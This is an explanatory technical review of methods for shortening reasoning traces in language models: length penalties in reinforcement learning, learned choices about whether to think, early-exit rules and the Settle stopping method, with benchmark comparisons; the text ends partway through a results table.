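Repeated attempts help most when a short trace has a reasonable chance of success. If a short trace solves a problem 30% of the time, four independent attempts include a correct answer 76% of the time, which beats one long trace that succeeds 60% of the time. If the problem needs more dependent steps than a short trace can hold, the short trace might succeed only 2% of the time, and four attempts would include a correct answer about 8% of the time.

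Pass@k also makes short attempts look more useful than they are, because a user without an answer key still needs a majority vote or some other way to choose among them.

Nohara and colleagues' results show that shorter traces can be the better choice even without a vote. On the 2024 AIME, a response from their 6,600-token model was more likely to be correct than one from their 12,000-token model, which used nearly twice as many tokens. Longer traces did make the most common answer more accurate, but the researchers compared models at the same number of samples, so voting with longer traces also used more tokens.

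## How can the training reward discourage needless thinking?

The obvious way to shorten traces is to charge for them, by subtracting a small amount from the reward for every token. But a flat charge can also teach a model to give up on hard questions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and every 1,000 tokens cost 0.02:

| Question | Response | Tokens | Correct | Expected reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
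| Easy | Think | 2,000 | 95% | 0.91 |
| Easy | Guess | 100 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Hard | Think | 8,000 | 10% | −0.06 |
| Hard | Guess | 100 | 1% | 0.01 |

The model earns more by guessing on the hard question, even though thinking makes it ten times as likely to be right.

In GRPO, a length penalty does the most harm on questions that no rollout solves, which would otherwise have no influence on the model. The shortest wrong answer gets the highest reward, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even a tiny difference in penalty into a large advantage. From these questions, the model learns only to be brief. Methods for discouraging needless thinking therefore differ mainly in when they apply the penalty.

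### Comparing rollouts for the same question

Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in January 2025, learned from a reward that compares each rollout's length $\ell$ with the shortest and longest rollouts for the same question:

$$b = 0.5 - \frac{\ell - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

A correct rollout receives $b$ in addition to its reward for being correct. A wrong one receives $b$ or zero, whichever is lower. Three correct rollouts of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens receive +0.5, 0 and −0.5. If all three were wrong, they would receive 0, 0 and −0.5, so a quick wrong answer earns no bonus. The longest still scores below the others, which leaves some pressure to give up on questions the model never solves. The formula also doesn't depend on the absolute size of the differences in length, so correct rollouts of 3,900, 4,000 and 4,100 tokens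 would receive the same +0.5, 0 and −0.5.

Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, trained Qwen3-8B with a length reward of this kind. Across seven benchmarks, its average response shrank from 8,298 to 4,583 tokens and its accuracy fell from 69.9% to 64.8%. Hard problems suffered most, with accuracy falling from 68.5% to 50.2% on the 2025 AIME but only from 93.6% to 92.2% on MATH-500. Cutting off rollouts at 8,000 tokens and later at 4,000 also reduced accuracy most on hard problems, lowering the AIME score to 55.5%.

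Arora and Zanette proposed a gentler penalty in 2025, which compares correct answers only with one another. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, and a correct one earns

$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell - \mu}{s}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct rollouts' lengths for that question, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the three correct rollouts above would earn 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. As long as $\alpha$ is below 1, every correct answer earns more than every wrong one. A question that no rollout solves has no effect on length.

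A long correct answer can still have a negative advantage. If all three rollouts are correct, the longest has a reward below the group's average, and GRPO would give it an advantage of −1.22 no matter how small $\alpha$ is.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

The right strength for a penalty can change during training, as the model's responses get shorter. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, set a target length $L$ and let the strength $\lambda$ adjust itself. A correct answer starts with a reward of 1 and a wrong one with −1. If a response is longer than the target, its reward falls by

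$$\lambda\left(\frac{\ell}{L} - 1\right)$$

but never below −1. After each update, $\lambda$ changes in proportion to how far the average length $\bar{\ell}$ is from the target:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar{\ell}}{L} - 1\right)$$

The method keeps $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With a target of 4,000 tokens and $\lambda = 0.1$, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.8. If the average response has 16,000 tokens and $\eta = 0.005$, $\lambda$ rises by 0.015. $\lambda$ falls once the average drops below the target.

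Responses shorter than the target earn no bonus. Wrong answers get the lowest possible reward whatever their length, so the model gains nothing by giving up quickly.

On four sets of competition problems, LEASH cut the average response of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B from 15,727 to 5,873 tokens, while accuracy rose from 33.1% to 33.9%. With a constant $\lambda$, the model scored 31.5% and averaged 6,635 tokens per response.

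With a target of 12,000 tokens, the stronger Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell from 75.5% to 74.6%, and its token use fell from 19,553 to 14,428. With a target of 8,000, its accuracy was 70.1% and it used 12,042 tokens. A constant penalty did about as well at the lower target, so adjusting the penalty did not prevent an overly strict target from reducing accuracy.

### Giving the model short traces to learn from

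Reinforcement learning can favour short traces only if the model writes some. Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, sampled 500 responses to one problem from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and hardly any had fewer than 1,000 tokens. They then cut the model's MATH-500 traces short and asked for an answer. With the first 75% of the trace, the model still solved over 90% of the problems it had originally solved. It solved about three-quarters of them with the first 50% and nearly half with the first 25%.

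Just-Enough Thinking (JET) adds shortened reasoning traces to the training data. The model first writes full rollouts. Software then cuts them at several points, adds a sentence saying there is enough information to answer, and lets the model finish. The model wrote everything before the cut, so the short examples resemble what it would normally produce. Among correct responses, the shortest gets the largest length reward and the longest gets a fixed minimum. Wrong responses get no length reward.

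On the 2024 AIME, JET raised the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model's accuracy from 28.7% to 32.0% and cut its responses from 11,046 to 6,641 tokens. On the much easier GSM8K, its accuracy rose from 76.0% to 83.8%, but its responses grew from 468 to 605 tokens.

Some of these gains come from reinforcement learning itself. Han and colleagues also trained both models with DAPO alone, without the shortened traces or JET's length reward. The 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 74.5% to 76.0% with DAPO alone and to 75.2% with JET. For that model, JET shortened responses but did not improve accuracy over DAPO alone.

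### Penalising parts of a trace

The rewards described so far penalise a trace as a whole, so they discourage a necessary calculation as much as the fifth check of the same result. Rakotonirina and colleagues propose penalising only the tokens after the first correct answer. If a correct response has 5,000 tokens and first states the right answer at token 3,000, the penalty is 2,000/5,000, or 0.4. If the model first states a wrong answer and corrects it only at the end, there is no penalty.

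Qwen3-8B, briefly fine-tuned on its own shortest correct responses and trained with this reward, scored 69.0% on the seven benchmarks and used 6,349 tokens. It lost far less accuracy than with the Kimi-style reward but saved fewer tokens. On one AIME problem, the original model reached the correct answer, 116, and then checked it seven more times. A variant trained on responses without a closing summary gave its answer without further checks.

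A model cannot follow this rule exactly, because it cannot reliably identify which of its answers is correct. It can only learn when its first answer tends to need checking. It could also avoid the penalty by doing all its checking before it states an answer.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWAP, a method that measures how much each part of a trace contributes. SWAP divides the trace into chunks of about 350 tokens. After each chunk, it computes the average per-token log-probability that the model gives the correct answer. The chunk's gain $g_k$ is the change in this average.

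SWAP sets the target length for a question at the median length of its correct rollouts. A correct rollout 50% longer than the target gets a total penalty of 0.5, which SWAP divides among the chunks in proportion to $\exp(-g_k/\tau)$, where $g_k$ is the gain from chunk $k$ and $\tau$ controls how strongly the split depends on gain. For example, with $\tau = 1$ and three chunks with gains of 1, 0 and 0, the useful chunk gets a penalty of 0.08 and the others get 0.21 each. SWAP also rewards chunks that raise the answer's probability above its previous best.

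To check that this gain reflects a chunk's usefulness, the researchers deleted single chunks from correct traces and had the model continue from there. Removing a high-gain chunk lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 1.3 for a low-gain one. They also trained versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model with different penalties and tested them on six benchmarks:

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
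|---|---:|---:|
| None (original model) | 42.3% | 9,988 |
| Rewards for answers and chunks, no length penalty | 45.7% | 6,613 |
| Same rewards, penalty divided evenly | 46.3% | 5,499 |
| Same rewards, penalty divided by gain (SWAP) | 46.5% | 4,367 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came without any length penalty. Concentrating the penalty on low-gain chunks reduced token use by a fifth compared with dividing it evenly, at about the same accuracy.

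*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides traces at the answers a model states along the way. Suppose a trace first gives 40, then the correct answer, 42, and then returns to 40. GRPO lowers the probability of every token in it. The paper's method, DASH, raises the probability of the part that led from 40 to 42 and lowers the probability of the part that led back. The credit shrinks each time the model restates the same correct answer without an error in between.

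Adding DASH to Dr. GRPO training made Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B abandon its approach 41% less often, but its responses stayed almost the same length. The model averaged 59.5% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.1% without DASH, though it did worse on the 2025 AIME, scoring 47.5% compared with 50.3%. When Lee and colleagues instead added a simple bonus for short correct answers to ordinary GRPO, the 2024 AIME score fell from 61.8% to 58.5%.

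### Deciding whether to think at all

A model saves the most tokens by skipping the reasoning trace, but it can answer only some questions well without one. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of Qwen2.5-7B that always thinks with one that never does. On MATH-500, the thinking version scored 90.6% with 8,309 tokens, and the non-thinking version scored 75.1% with 1,890. On the 2024 AIME, they scored 65.6% and 25.5%, respectively.

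The choice can come down to one token at the start of the response, which either begins a trace or closes the thinking block immediately. Several methods train this choice with reinforcement learning:

- AdaptThink adds a small bonus to direct answers and compares each response with the original model's accuracy on that question. With a bonus of 0.05, answering directly pays if it is right 92% of the time and thinking is right 95% of the time. It doesn't pay if the figures are 20% and 60%.
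- Thinkless trains the model to begin each response with a token for a short or a long answer. It computes the loss for that token separately from the loss for the rest of the response.
- AutoThink starts from the discovery that an ellipsis in the prompt makes distilled models think on some attempts and answer directly on others. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, then shape this choice in several stages with different rewards. They report that accuracy on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model rose by 6.4% in relative terms, with 52% fewer tokens.

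### How the choice collapses

Training a model to decide when to think can collapse, leaving a model that always thinks or never does. A distilled reasoning model starts out thinking nearly every time, so it writes few direct answers for the training to reinforce. A reward that depends only on correctness also tends to favor thinking.

A bonus for direct answers can make the model think too little. Suppose a group has four direct answers and four with reasoning traces, all correct, and the direct answers earn 1.5 instead of 1. The mean reward is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the direct answers have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The update then discourages the traces even though they led to correct answers. If the model eventually thinks in only 1% of its attempts, 92% of groups of eight will contain no trace, so training will rarely provide evidence that thinking would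 have helped.

As a safeguard, AdaptThink forces half of the rollouts for each question into each mode so that the two can be compared. Xu and colleagues instead compute the advantages from correctness alone and then add a bonus to correct direct answers. In the example, the correct traces would have an advantage of zero instead of −1.

Their method also reduces a bias towards direct answers. GRPO divides by response length, so the token that chooses the mode has less weight in long responses than in short ones. The method narrows this gap and gives the token ten times its normal weight. Without the extra weight, the balance between the two modes hardly changed during training.

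On average over MATH-500 and two years of the AIME, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.6 points higher than the version that always thinks and used 43.9% fewer tokens. It answered 77.6% of the MATH-500 problems directly but only 12.5% of the 2024 AIME problems. From the same starting point, AdaptThink matched the accuracy of always thinking with 39.9% fewer tokens, and Thinkless scored half a point lower with 41.6% fewer.

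### Training only the choice

Most of the compute in these methods goes to training on thousands of tokens per response. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces Root-token Policy Optimization (RPO), which trains only the choice of whether to think. The model first learns to answer both with and without thinking by fine-tuning on its own correct answers. After this, a single newline following the tag that opens the thinking block leads to a reasoning trace, and a double newline, which is a different token, leads to a direct answer.

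For each question, RPO forces the model to generate eight responses in each mode. A mode's reward is the number of correct answers it produced, with slightly more credit for direct ones. RPO compares this reward with the same mode's average across the batch, so neither mode can gain on every question at once. The update changes the model only through the probability of the newline token. Kim and colleagues estimate that RPO takes about 2% of AdaptThink's training compute for an 8-billion-parameter model.

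The savings in training came with a large loss of accuracy. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens | Responses with a trace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original, always thinking | 78.6% | 11,970 | 100% |
| Original, never thinking | 43.4% | 3,308 | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on both modes | 63.8% | 9,467 | 57.3% |
| After RPO | 62.0% | 9,202 | 44.8% |

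The original model would have done better by choosing at random when to think. If it thought in 68% of its attempts, it would use the same 9,202 tokens on average and score about 67%. Most of the loss came from fine-tuning, and RPO did not recover it. Kim and colleagues got better results with some other models, and they recommend RPO as a low-compute, adjustable way to choose between modes, not as a replacement for fine-tuning.

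AdaptThink averaged 56.5% on MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME with the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, close to the original model's 56.3%, while RPO averaged 51.3%. AdaptThink trains the whole response, so it can improve the reasoning traces and the direct answers as well as the choice between them.

### Small distilled models and stronger ones

Papers on length penalties often report that a model became both shorter and more accurate. Most of these results come from small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table lists the averages from each study. The studies used different benchmarks, so the rows are best read as changes within one study:

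| Method | Model | Accuracy before → after | Tokens before → after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LEASH | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.1% → 33.9% | 15,727 → 5,873 |
| SWAP | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.3% → 46.5% | 9,988 → 4,367 |
| SWAP | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.8% → 59.5% | 11,733 → 5,872 |
| Penalty after first correct answer | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.3% → 50.4% | 6,272 → 5,133 |
| LEASH, 12,000-token target | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.5% → 74.6% | 19,553 → 14,428 |
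| LEASH, 8,000-token target | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.5% → 70.1% | 19,553 → 12,042 |
| Penalty after first correct answer | Qwen3-8B | 69.9% → 69.0% | 8,298 → 6,349 |
| Penalty after first correct answer | Qwen3-32B | 74.8% → 72.1% | 7,294 → 4,280 |
| SWAP | Qwen3-14B | 75.9% → 77.6% | 8,325 → 4,324 |

Accuracy rose or held steady in all the R1-distilled models and fell in all but one of the stronger models. One likely reason is that DeepSeek trained the distilled models only by imitation. Almost any reinforcement learning improves them, so when the trained model is compared with the original, that improvement is attributed to the length method. Token caps may also matter, because shortening responses lets the model finish them. In the LEASH tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 16,722 tokens on the 2024 AIME under a cap of 32,768, so many of its responses probably ended without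 an answer.

SWAP's result on Qwen3-14B is the exception. Li and colleagues also trained that model with ordinary GRPO, which reached 77.4% accuracy with 6,975 tokens, while SWAP reached 77.6% with 38% fewer tokens. Comparing SWAP with GRPO, rather than with the untrained model, gives better evidence that a length penalty can remove needless text from a capable model. But the largest model in any of these tests has 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1, and its accuracy fell by 2.7 points.

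### Beyond mathematics

These methods train mostly on mathematics, and how much they shorten traces in other subjects varies. With the penalty after the first correct answer, Qwen3-8B used 30% fewer tokens on CommonsenseQA, and its accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.2%. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, it used 11% fewer tokens, and its accuracy fell from 73.1% to 71.7%.

The effect on accuracy is less predictable when a model learns to choose between thinking and answering directly. Xu and colleagues' method raised accuracy on GPQA from 47.5% to 50.4% while using about half the tokens. After RPO, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 58.8% to 55.4% on GPQA Diamond and much further on LiveCodeBench, from 49.5% to 35.4%.

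Large gains by small models on GPQA should be treated with some caution. JET raised the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model from 32.3% to 43.4% on GPQA Diamond, but DAPO alone raised it to 37.9%. In the LEASH tests, the same model rose from 17.2% to 22.7% on GPQA. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so part of that gain probably came from giving more answers the grader could read.

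### When a judge scores quality

Many of these methods apply the length reward only to correct answers. This is harder for advice or creative writing, where a judge gives a graded score with no clear line between success and failure. The scores within a group can also be so close that a small length bonus changes which responses the training favours.

Suppose four responses have quality scores of 0.70, 0.70, 0.72 and 0.72, with a mean of 0.71. If one of the weaker responses is short and earns a bonus of 0.06, the mean rises to 0.725. Both better responses are now below average, so training makes them less likely, although their scores have not changed.

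Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often this happens by applying an existing length reward, GR³, to stored groups of responses. GR³ reversed the sign of 11.7% of the advantages when the quality scores were on a graded scale, but only 0.3% when they converted the same scores to pass or fail.

Their own method, QGLAS, computes the advantages from quality alone. Among the responses with a positive advantage, it then gives a bonus to those shorter than the average for these responses. The bonus cannot change the sign of an advantage, and it shrinks when these responses differ clearly in quality. Xu and colleagues likewise add their bonus for direct answers after computing the advantages.

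The researchers trained two models on 13,000 open-ended prompts and compared QGLAS with GR³ and with GRLC, a length reward from NVIDIA. The scores average three benchmarks, for precise instructions, difficult requests and creative writing:

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Quality reward only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
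| GR³ | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| GRLC | 29.1 | 2,877 | 54.8 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept nearly all of the improvement from the quality reward while using about a third fewer tokens. That improvement came from the requests and the creative writing, where GPT-4.1 judged the answers. But on IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, the quality reward alone lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 53.0 to 40.1, and with QGLAS the model scored 39.0.

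## How can a model recognise the point at which more thinking will not change its answer?

A length penalty puts a price on tokens during training. To respond sensibly to a price, a model also has to judge what further thinking would gain on the question at hand. Let a right answer be worth 1. If $P$ is the chance that the current answer is right, $P'$ the chance after more thinking and $c$ the cost of the extra tokens, the model should continue only if

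$$P' - P > c$$

Suppose the penalty for every 1,000 more tokens is 0.02. The model should stop if those tokens would raise its chance of answering correctly from 0.90 to 0.91, but continue if they would raise it from 0.50 to 0.60. Looking only 1,000 tokens ahead can make the model stop too early, because a new approach may gain nothing in its first 1,000 tokens but raise the chance from 0.50 to 0.80 after 3,000, for a total penalty of only 0.06.

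One possible sign that more thinking will add little is the model's confidence in its current answer, which is available without an answer key or the rest of the trace. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, examined 480 traces that a Nemotron model wrote for AIME problems. Just before each "Wait", they prompted the model for a trial answer and compared it with the answer at the end of the trace. The more confident the model was in its trial answer, the less accuracy it gained on average by continuing. The model still wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after its confidence first reached 0.95.

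More thinking can also lower accuracy. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, found that late thinking by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B turned a right answer into a wrong one on 21.0% of their development problems and corrected a wrong one on 5.1%. Stopping at the best moment would have raised accuracy from 66.4% to 82.3%. That is an upper bound calculated in hindsight, and some of the lost right answers may come from traces that hit the token cap before giving an answer.

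### Forcing a trace to stop or continue

Software outside the model can control how long it reasons. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, selected for difficulty, variety and quality. They then controlled the length of the model's traces with a method called budget forcing. To shorten a trace, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token and asks for the final answer. To lengthen one, it blocks that token and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work.

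Lengthening the model's thinking raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off as the software stopped the model from ending its thinking more times, and the model sometimes fell into repetitive loops.

Cutting traces short works better than it might seem, because a model can often give the right answer before it would choose to. When Brown and colleagues stopped Qwen3-4B at 2,560 tokens on MATH-500, it had finished with a right answer only 36% of the time. Prompting the unfinished responses for an answer raised this to 81%. With such prompts, higher caps gave these results:

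| Token cap | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,048 | 78.0% | 1,950 |
| 4,096 | 87.7% | 3,115 |
| 8,192 | 93.5% | 4,198 |
| 16,384 | 95.7% | 4,869 |

Raising the cap from 8,192 to 16,384 added 2.3 points and used 671 more tokens per response, a gain of about 3.4 points per 1,000 tokens. With a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, the highest cap is therefore the best of the four. But a cap high enough for the hardest questions does not shorten responses to the easy ones.

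### Exits based on a trial answer

Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning, or DEER, makes a separate decision for each question without retraining the model. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, describe it as follows:

1. When the model writes a word such as "Wait", the software replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer.
2. The model writes a trial answer.
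3. At each token of that answer, the software records the probability of the most likely token. The average of these probabilities is the confidence.
4. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.95, the software ends the trace and the model writes its answer. Otherwise the software discards the trial answer and the model resumes thinking.

Averaging the probabilities can hide doubt about one part of an answer. If the three digits of a trial answer have probabilities of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.88, the average is 0.96 and the trace ends, even though the model had a 12% chance of writing a different last digit.

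In tests on four benchmarks, DEER raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B from 70.5% to 74.6% and cut its responses from 3,785 to 2,398 tokens. Part of this gain may come from a weak baseline, since the model scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME without DEER, while DeepSeek had reported 72.6%. Jayabahu and Adeleke found that a smaller model in the same family often ran to the token cap when it always chose the most likely token, so DEER was partly helping it by stopping traces that would otherwise have continued to the cap.

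Yang, Si and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to 11 models and ten benchmarks in the conference version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*. They report average reductions of 19.1% to 80.1% in trace length, with slightly higher accuracy. When other researchers ran DEER, their results varied much more:

| Tested by | Model and benchmark | Accuracy without → with DEER | Change in tokens |
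|---|---|---:|---:|
| Brown and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 93.9% → 94.8% | −24% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 94.8% → 84.8% | −75% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Nemotron-Nano-8B, HumanEval | 89.7% → 47.1% | −86% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | Nemotron-Nano-8B, LiveCodeBench | 44.2% → 17.4% | −85% |
| Hosseini and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2025 | 52.7% → 52.7% | 0% |

Yang and colleagues reported a small gain on programming problems, including HumanEval, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on the model and the implementation.

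Qwen3 models are overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER also requires them to produce the end-of-thinking token after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500, and the end-of-thinking token alone gave higher accuracy than confidence alone. Whether a model tends to stop after stating an answer therefore seems to help indicate whether the answer is right.

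### Reading correctness from inside the network

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's activations, the internal numbers it computes at each token. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used probes to test whether a model's activations indicate that an intermediate answer is correct. They split reasoning traces at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had Gemini 2.0 Flash find the answer in each chunk and compare it with the known solution. They then trained the probe to predict, from the last layer's activations at the end of each chunk, whether the chunk's answer was correct. In many cases a weighted sum of the activations was enough to predict this.

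The probes were usually well calibrated, meaning that about 85% of answers scored near 0.85 were correct. They could also predict correctness before the answer appeared. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, the probe was about 65% accurate a tenth of the way through a chunk and 79% accurate at the end.

Zhang and colleagues then cut that model's traces at the first answer whose score passed a threshold:

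| Exit rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 88.6% | 0% |
| Score above 0.90 | 88.6% | 19% |
| Score above 0.85 | 88.2% | 24% |

Stopping every trace after the same number of intermediate answers scored about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% for a probe threshold that used a similar number of tokens.

The activations therefore contain information that the model does not fully use when it decides whether to stop. But a probe may need retraining for each kind of question. A probe trained on MATH problems ranked AIME answers fairly well, but its scores were off by an average of 28 percentage points, compared with 10 for a probe trained on AIME problems. Probes trained on grade-school mathematics did little better than chance on logic puzzles.

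A probe also estimates only $P$, the chance that the current answer is right, and not how much more thinking would raise that chance. When an answer has a 30% chance of being right, another 5,000 tokens may be worthwhile if the model has a promising alternative, but not if it has nothing left to try.

### Exits with a stated risk of error

A company that runs a model for customers may want to limit how many right answers it loses to early exit. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) counts a question as lost if the model would have answered it correctly with its full trace but answers it wrongly after an early exit. The risk is the share of all questions lost. Accuracy can fall by less than this, because early exit also preserves some right answers that the model would later have abandoned. If early exit loses 5% of questions and saves 2%, accuracy falls by 3 percentage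 points.

The procedure tests many candidate rules on calibration questions with known answers. A statistical method called Learn-then-Test keeps only the rules shown, at a chosen confidence level, to have a risk below a target. The company then uses the one that needs the least compute. When there are few calibration questions, a rule's measured risk must be well below the target for the rule to pass. For example, a single rule tested on 99 questions can lose at most one if a standard binomial test is to show with 95% confidence that it loses fewer than 5% of questions.

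One of their examples shows why simple rules can fail. The ages of Darrell and Allen are in the ratio 7:11 and sum to 162, and the question asks for Allen's age in ten years. Qwen3-32B gave these trial answers as its trace grew:

| Tokens of thinking | Trial answer |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 99 |
| 128 | 99 |
| 256 | 112 |
| 384 | 119 |
| 512 | 109 |
| 768 | 109 |
| 1,024 | 109 |

The right answer is 109. The model at first answered 99, which is Allen's age now, because it left out the ten years. A rule that stopped as soon as two trial answers agreed would have returned 99 after 128 tokens.

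Dong and colleagues compared two kinds of stopping rule across 15 combinations of model and task: a single token limit for every question in a task, and a small classifier that used features of the trial answers, such as their probabilities. With the same limit on risk, the token limit saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the classifier 22.7%, but the gap varied widely between tasks. When each rule could lose at most 5% of questions, the classifier's savings with Qwen3-32B were 17.0 percentage points higher than the token limit's on GSM8K, but 14.3 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. If a study compares an exit rule only with full traces, a well-chosen token limit may therefore have produced some of the same savings.

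The guarantee holds only for questions like those used in calibration. Rules calibrated on one benchmark and used on another exceeded the 5% target in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new benchmark fixed this.

### Settle: labelling the points where an answer lasts

All these methods need extra software to monitor the trace while the model writes it. Settle, the method of Brown and colleagues, instead trains the model's own end-of-thinking token, so the finished model needs no such software.

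Settle starts with complete traces that the model has already written. It marks up to 40 points in each, at paragraph breaks and before words such as "Wait". At each of these points, and at the end of the trace, the software copies the trace so far, closes the copy, and has the model write an answer of at most 16 tokens, called a readout.

A point is stable if its readout and every later one agree with the readout at the end. Write $a_1,\dots,a_K$ for the readouts, $a_T$ for the one at the end, and $E(a,b)=1$ when two answers are mathematically equal and 0 otherwise. The label for point $j$ is

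$$y_j = \prod_{k=j}^{K} E(a_k, a_T)$$

One disagreement makes the product zero for that point and every earlier one. In a problem about a pie chart, the readout first gave the correct answer, 107°, after 1,235 tokens. It later changed to 106°, then returned to 107° and stayed there from token 1,573 onward. Settle labels the points from token 1,573 onward "stop" and all earlier points "continue".

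Of 500 traces by Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, 87.8% reached a correct answer early that stayed the same in every later readout. Half of those traces reached it within the first 21.1% of their length.

### The loss on the end-of-thinking token

Let $p_j$ be the probability that the model gives the end-of-thinking token at labelled point $j$. For each trace, Settle minimises

$$-\sum_{j}\big[\,w\,y_j \log p_j + (1-y_j)\log(1-p_j)\,\big] + \lambda \sum_{t} \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{orig},t}\,\|\,p_{\theta,t}\big)$$

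The first sum raises the probability of stopping at stable points and lowers it at the others. The second sum covers the remaining positions in the response, where the KL divergence penalises the model for departing from the original model's next-token predictions.

The weight $w$ acts much like the price of tokens. Suppose the model can tell only that a fraction $f$ of points like the current one are stable. Ignoring the KL term, the loss is lowest when

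$$\frac{p}{1-p} = w\,\frac{f}{1-f}$$

The odds of stopping are $w$ times the odds that the answer has settled. With $w = 0.10$, the model has an even chance of stopping when the odds that the answer has settled are 10 to 1. With $w = 0.25$, odds of 4 to 1 are enough, so the model stops sooner.

Settle assigns labels based on whether the answer changed. If it never did, Settle labels every point before a needless check "stop". Ordinary fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a model to copy checks whether or not they were useful.

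The KL term was essential. Without it, 5,995 of 6,000 responses contained no final answer that the grader could extract, and accuracy was 0.03%. The models repeated the end-of-thinking token or left out the answer. The rest of the loss applies to only one token at a few points, so it does not preserve the model's ability to write everything else.

### How well Settle works

Brown and colleagues trained on 1,000 traces from 50 problems, which took about 56 minutes on one GPU for Qwen3-4B. The table shows their results on MATH-500 with a cap of 16,384 tokens, except for the row with a lower cap. Every method gets credit for answers that the model gives when prompted at the cap:

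| Method | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 95.23% | 4,829 |
| Original model, cap of 4,096 | 87.70% | 3,115 |
| Fine-tuning on traces cut at the first stable answer | 87.53% | 2,345 |
| Same, with a strong KL term | 93.86% | 3,884 |
| Fine-tuning on the shortest correct responses | 95.30% | 4,493 |
| DEER, with more frequent checks | 94.81% | 3,153 |
| Settle, $w = 0.10$ | 94.73% | 2,904 |
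| Settle, $w = 0.25$ | 93.71% | 2,356 |

With $w = 0.10$, Settle used 40% fewer tokens than the original model and lost half a point of accuracy. It scored 7 points higher than the 4,096-token cap while using fewer tokens.

The comparison with shortened traces isolates the effect of training the decision to stop. Both methods used the same source traces and stable points, and with $w = 0.25$ they produced responses of almost the same length, but Settle scored about 6 points higher. Fine-tuning on a shortened trace makes the model imitate every token, including the ending, whereas Settle changes the stopping decision and holds the model's other predictions in place. JET also shows a model shortened traces, but it uses reinforcement learning to favour those that lead to correct answers.

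Settle's lead over DEER is much smaller, at about 8% fewer tokens for the same accuracy. Its speed advantage is larger because it doesn't generate trial answers. With 32 questions running at once, 100 problems took 302 seconds with Settle and 521 with DEER. The original model took 324 seconds, so Settle's large saving in tokens cut the total time by only 7%. For single questions, the median time fell from 13.25 to 7.66 seconds.

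Training also made the probability of the end-of-thinking token a better indicator of whether the model had reached a lasting correct answer. The researchers compared pairs of points at the same number of tokens, where only one point had a lasting correct answer. The original model gave that point the higher stopping probability in 51% of pairs, about chance, and Settle did so in 81%. Because length was the same within each pair, Settle was not relying on length alone.

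On other benchmarks, the savings carried over more reliably than the accuracy:

| Benchmark | Accuracy before → after | Tokens saved |
|---|---:|---:|
| GSM8K | 95.1% → 94.5% | 43% |
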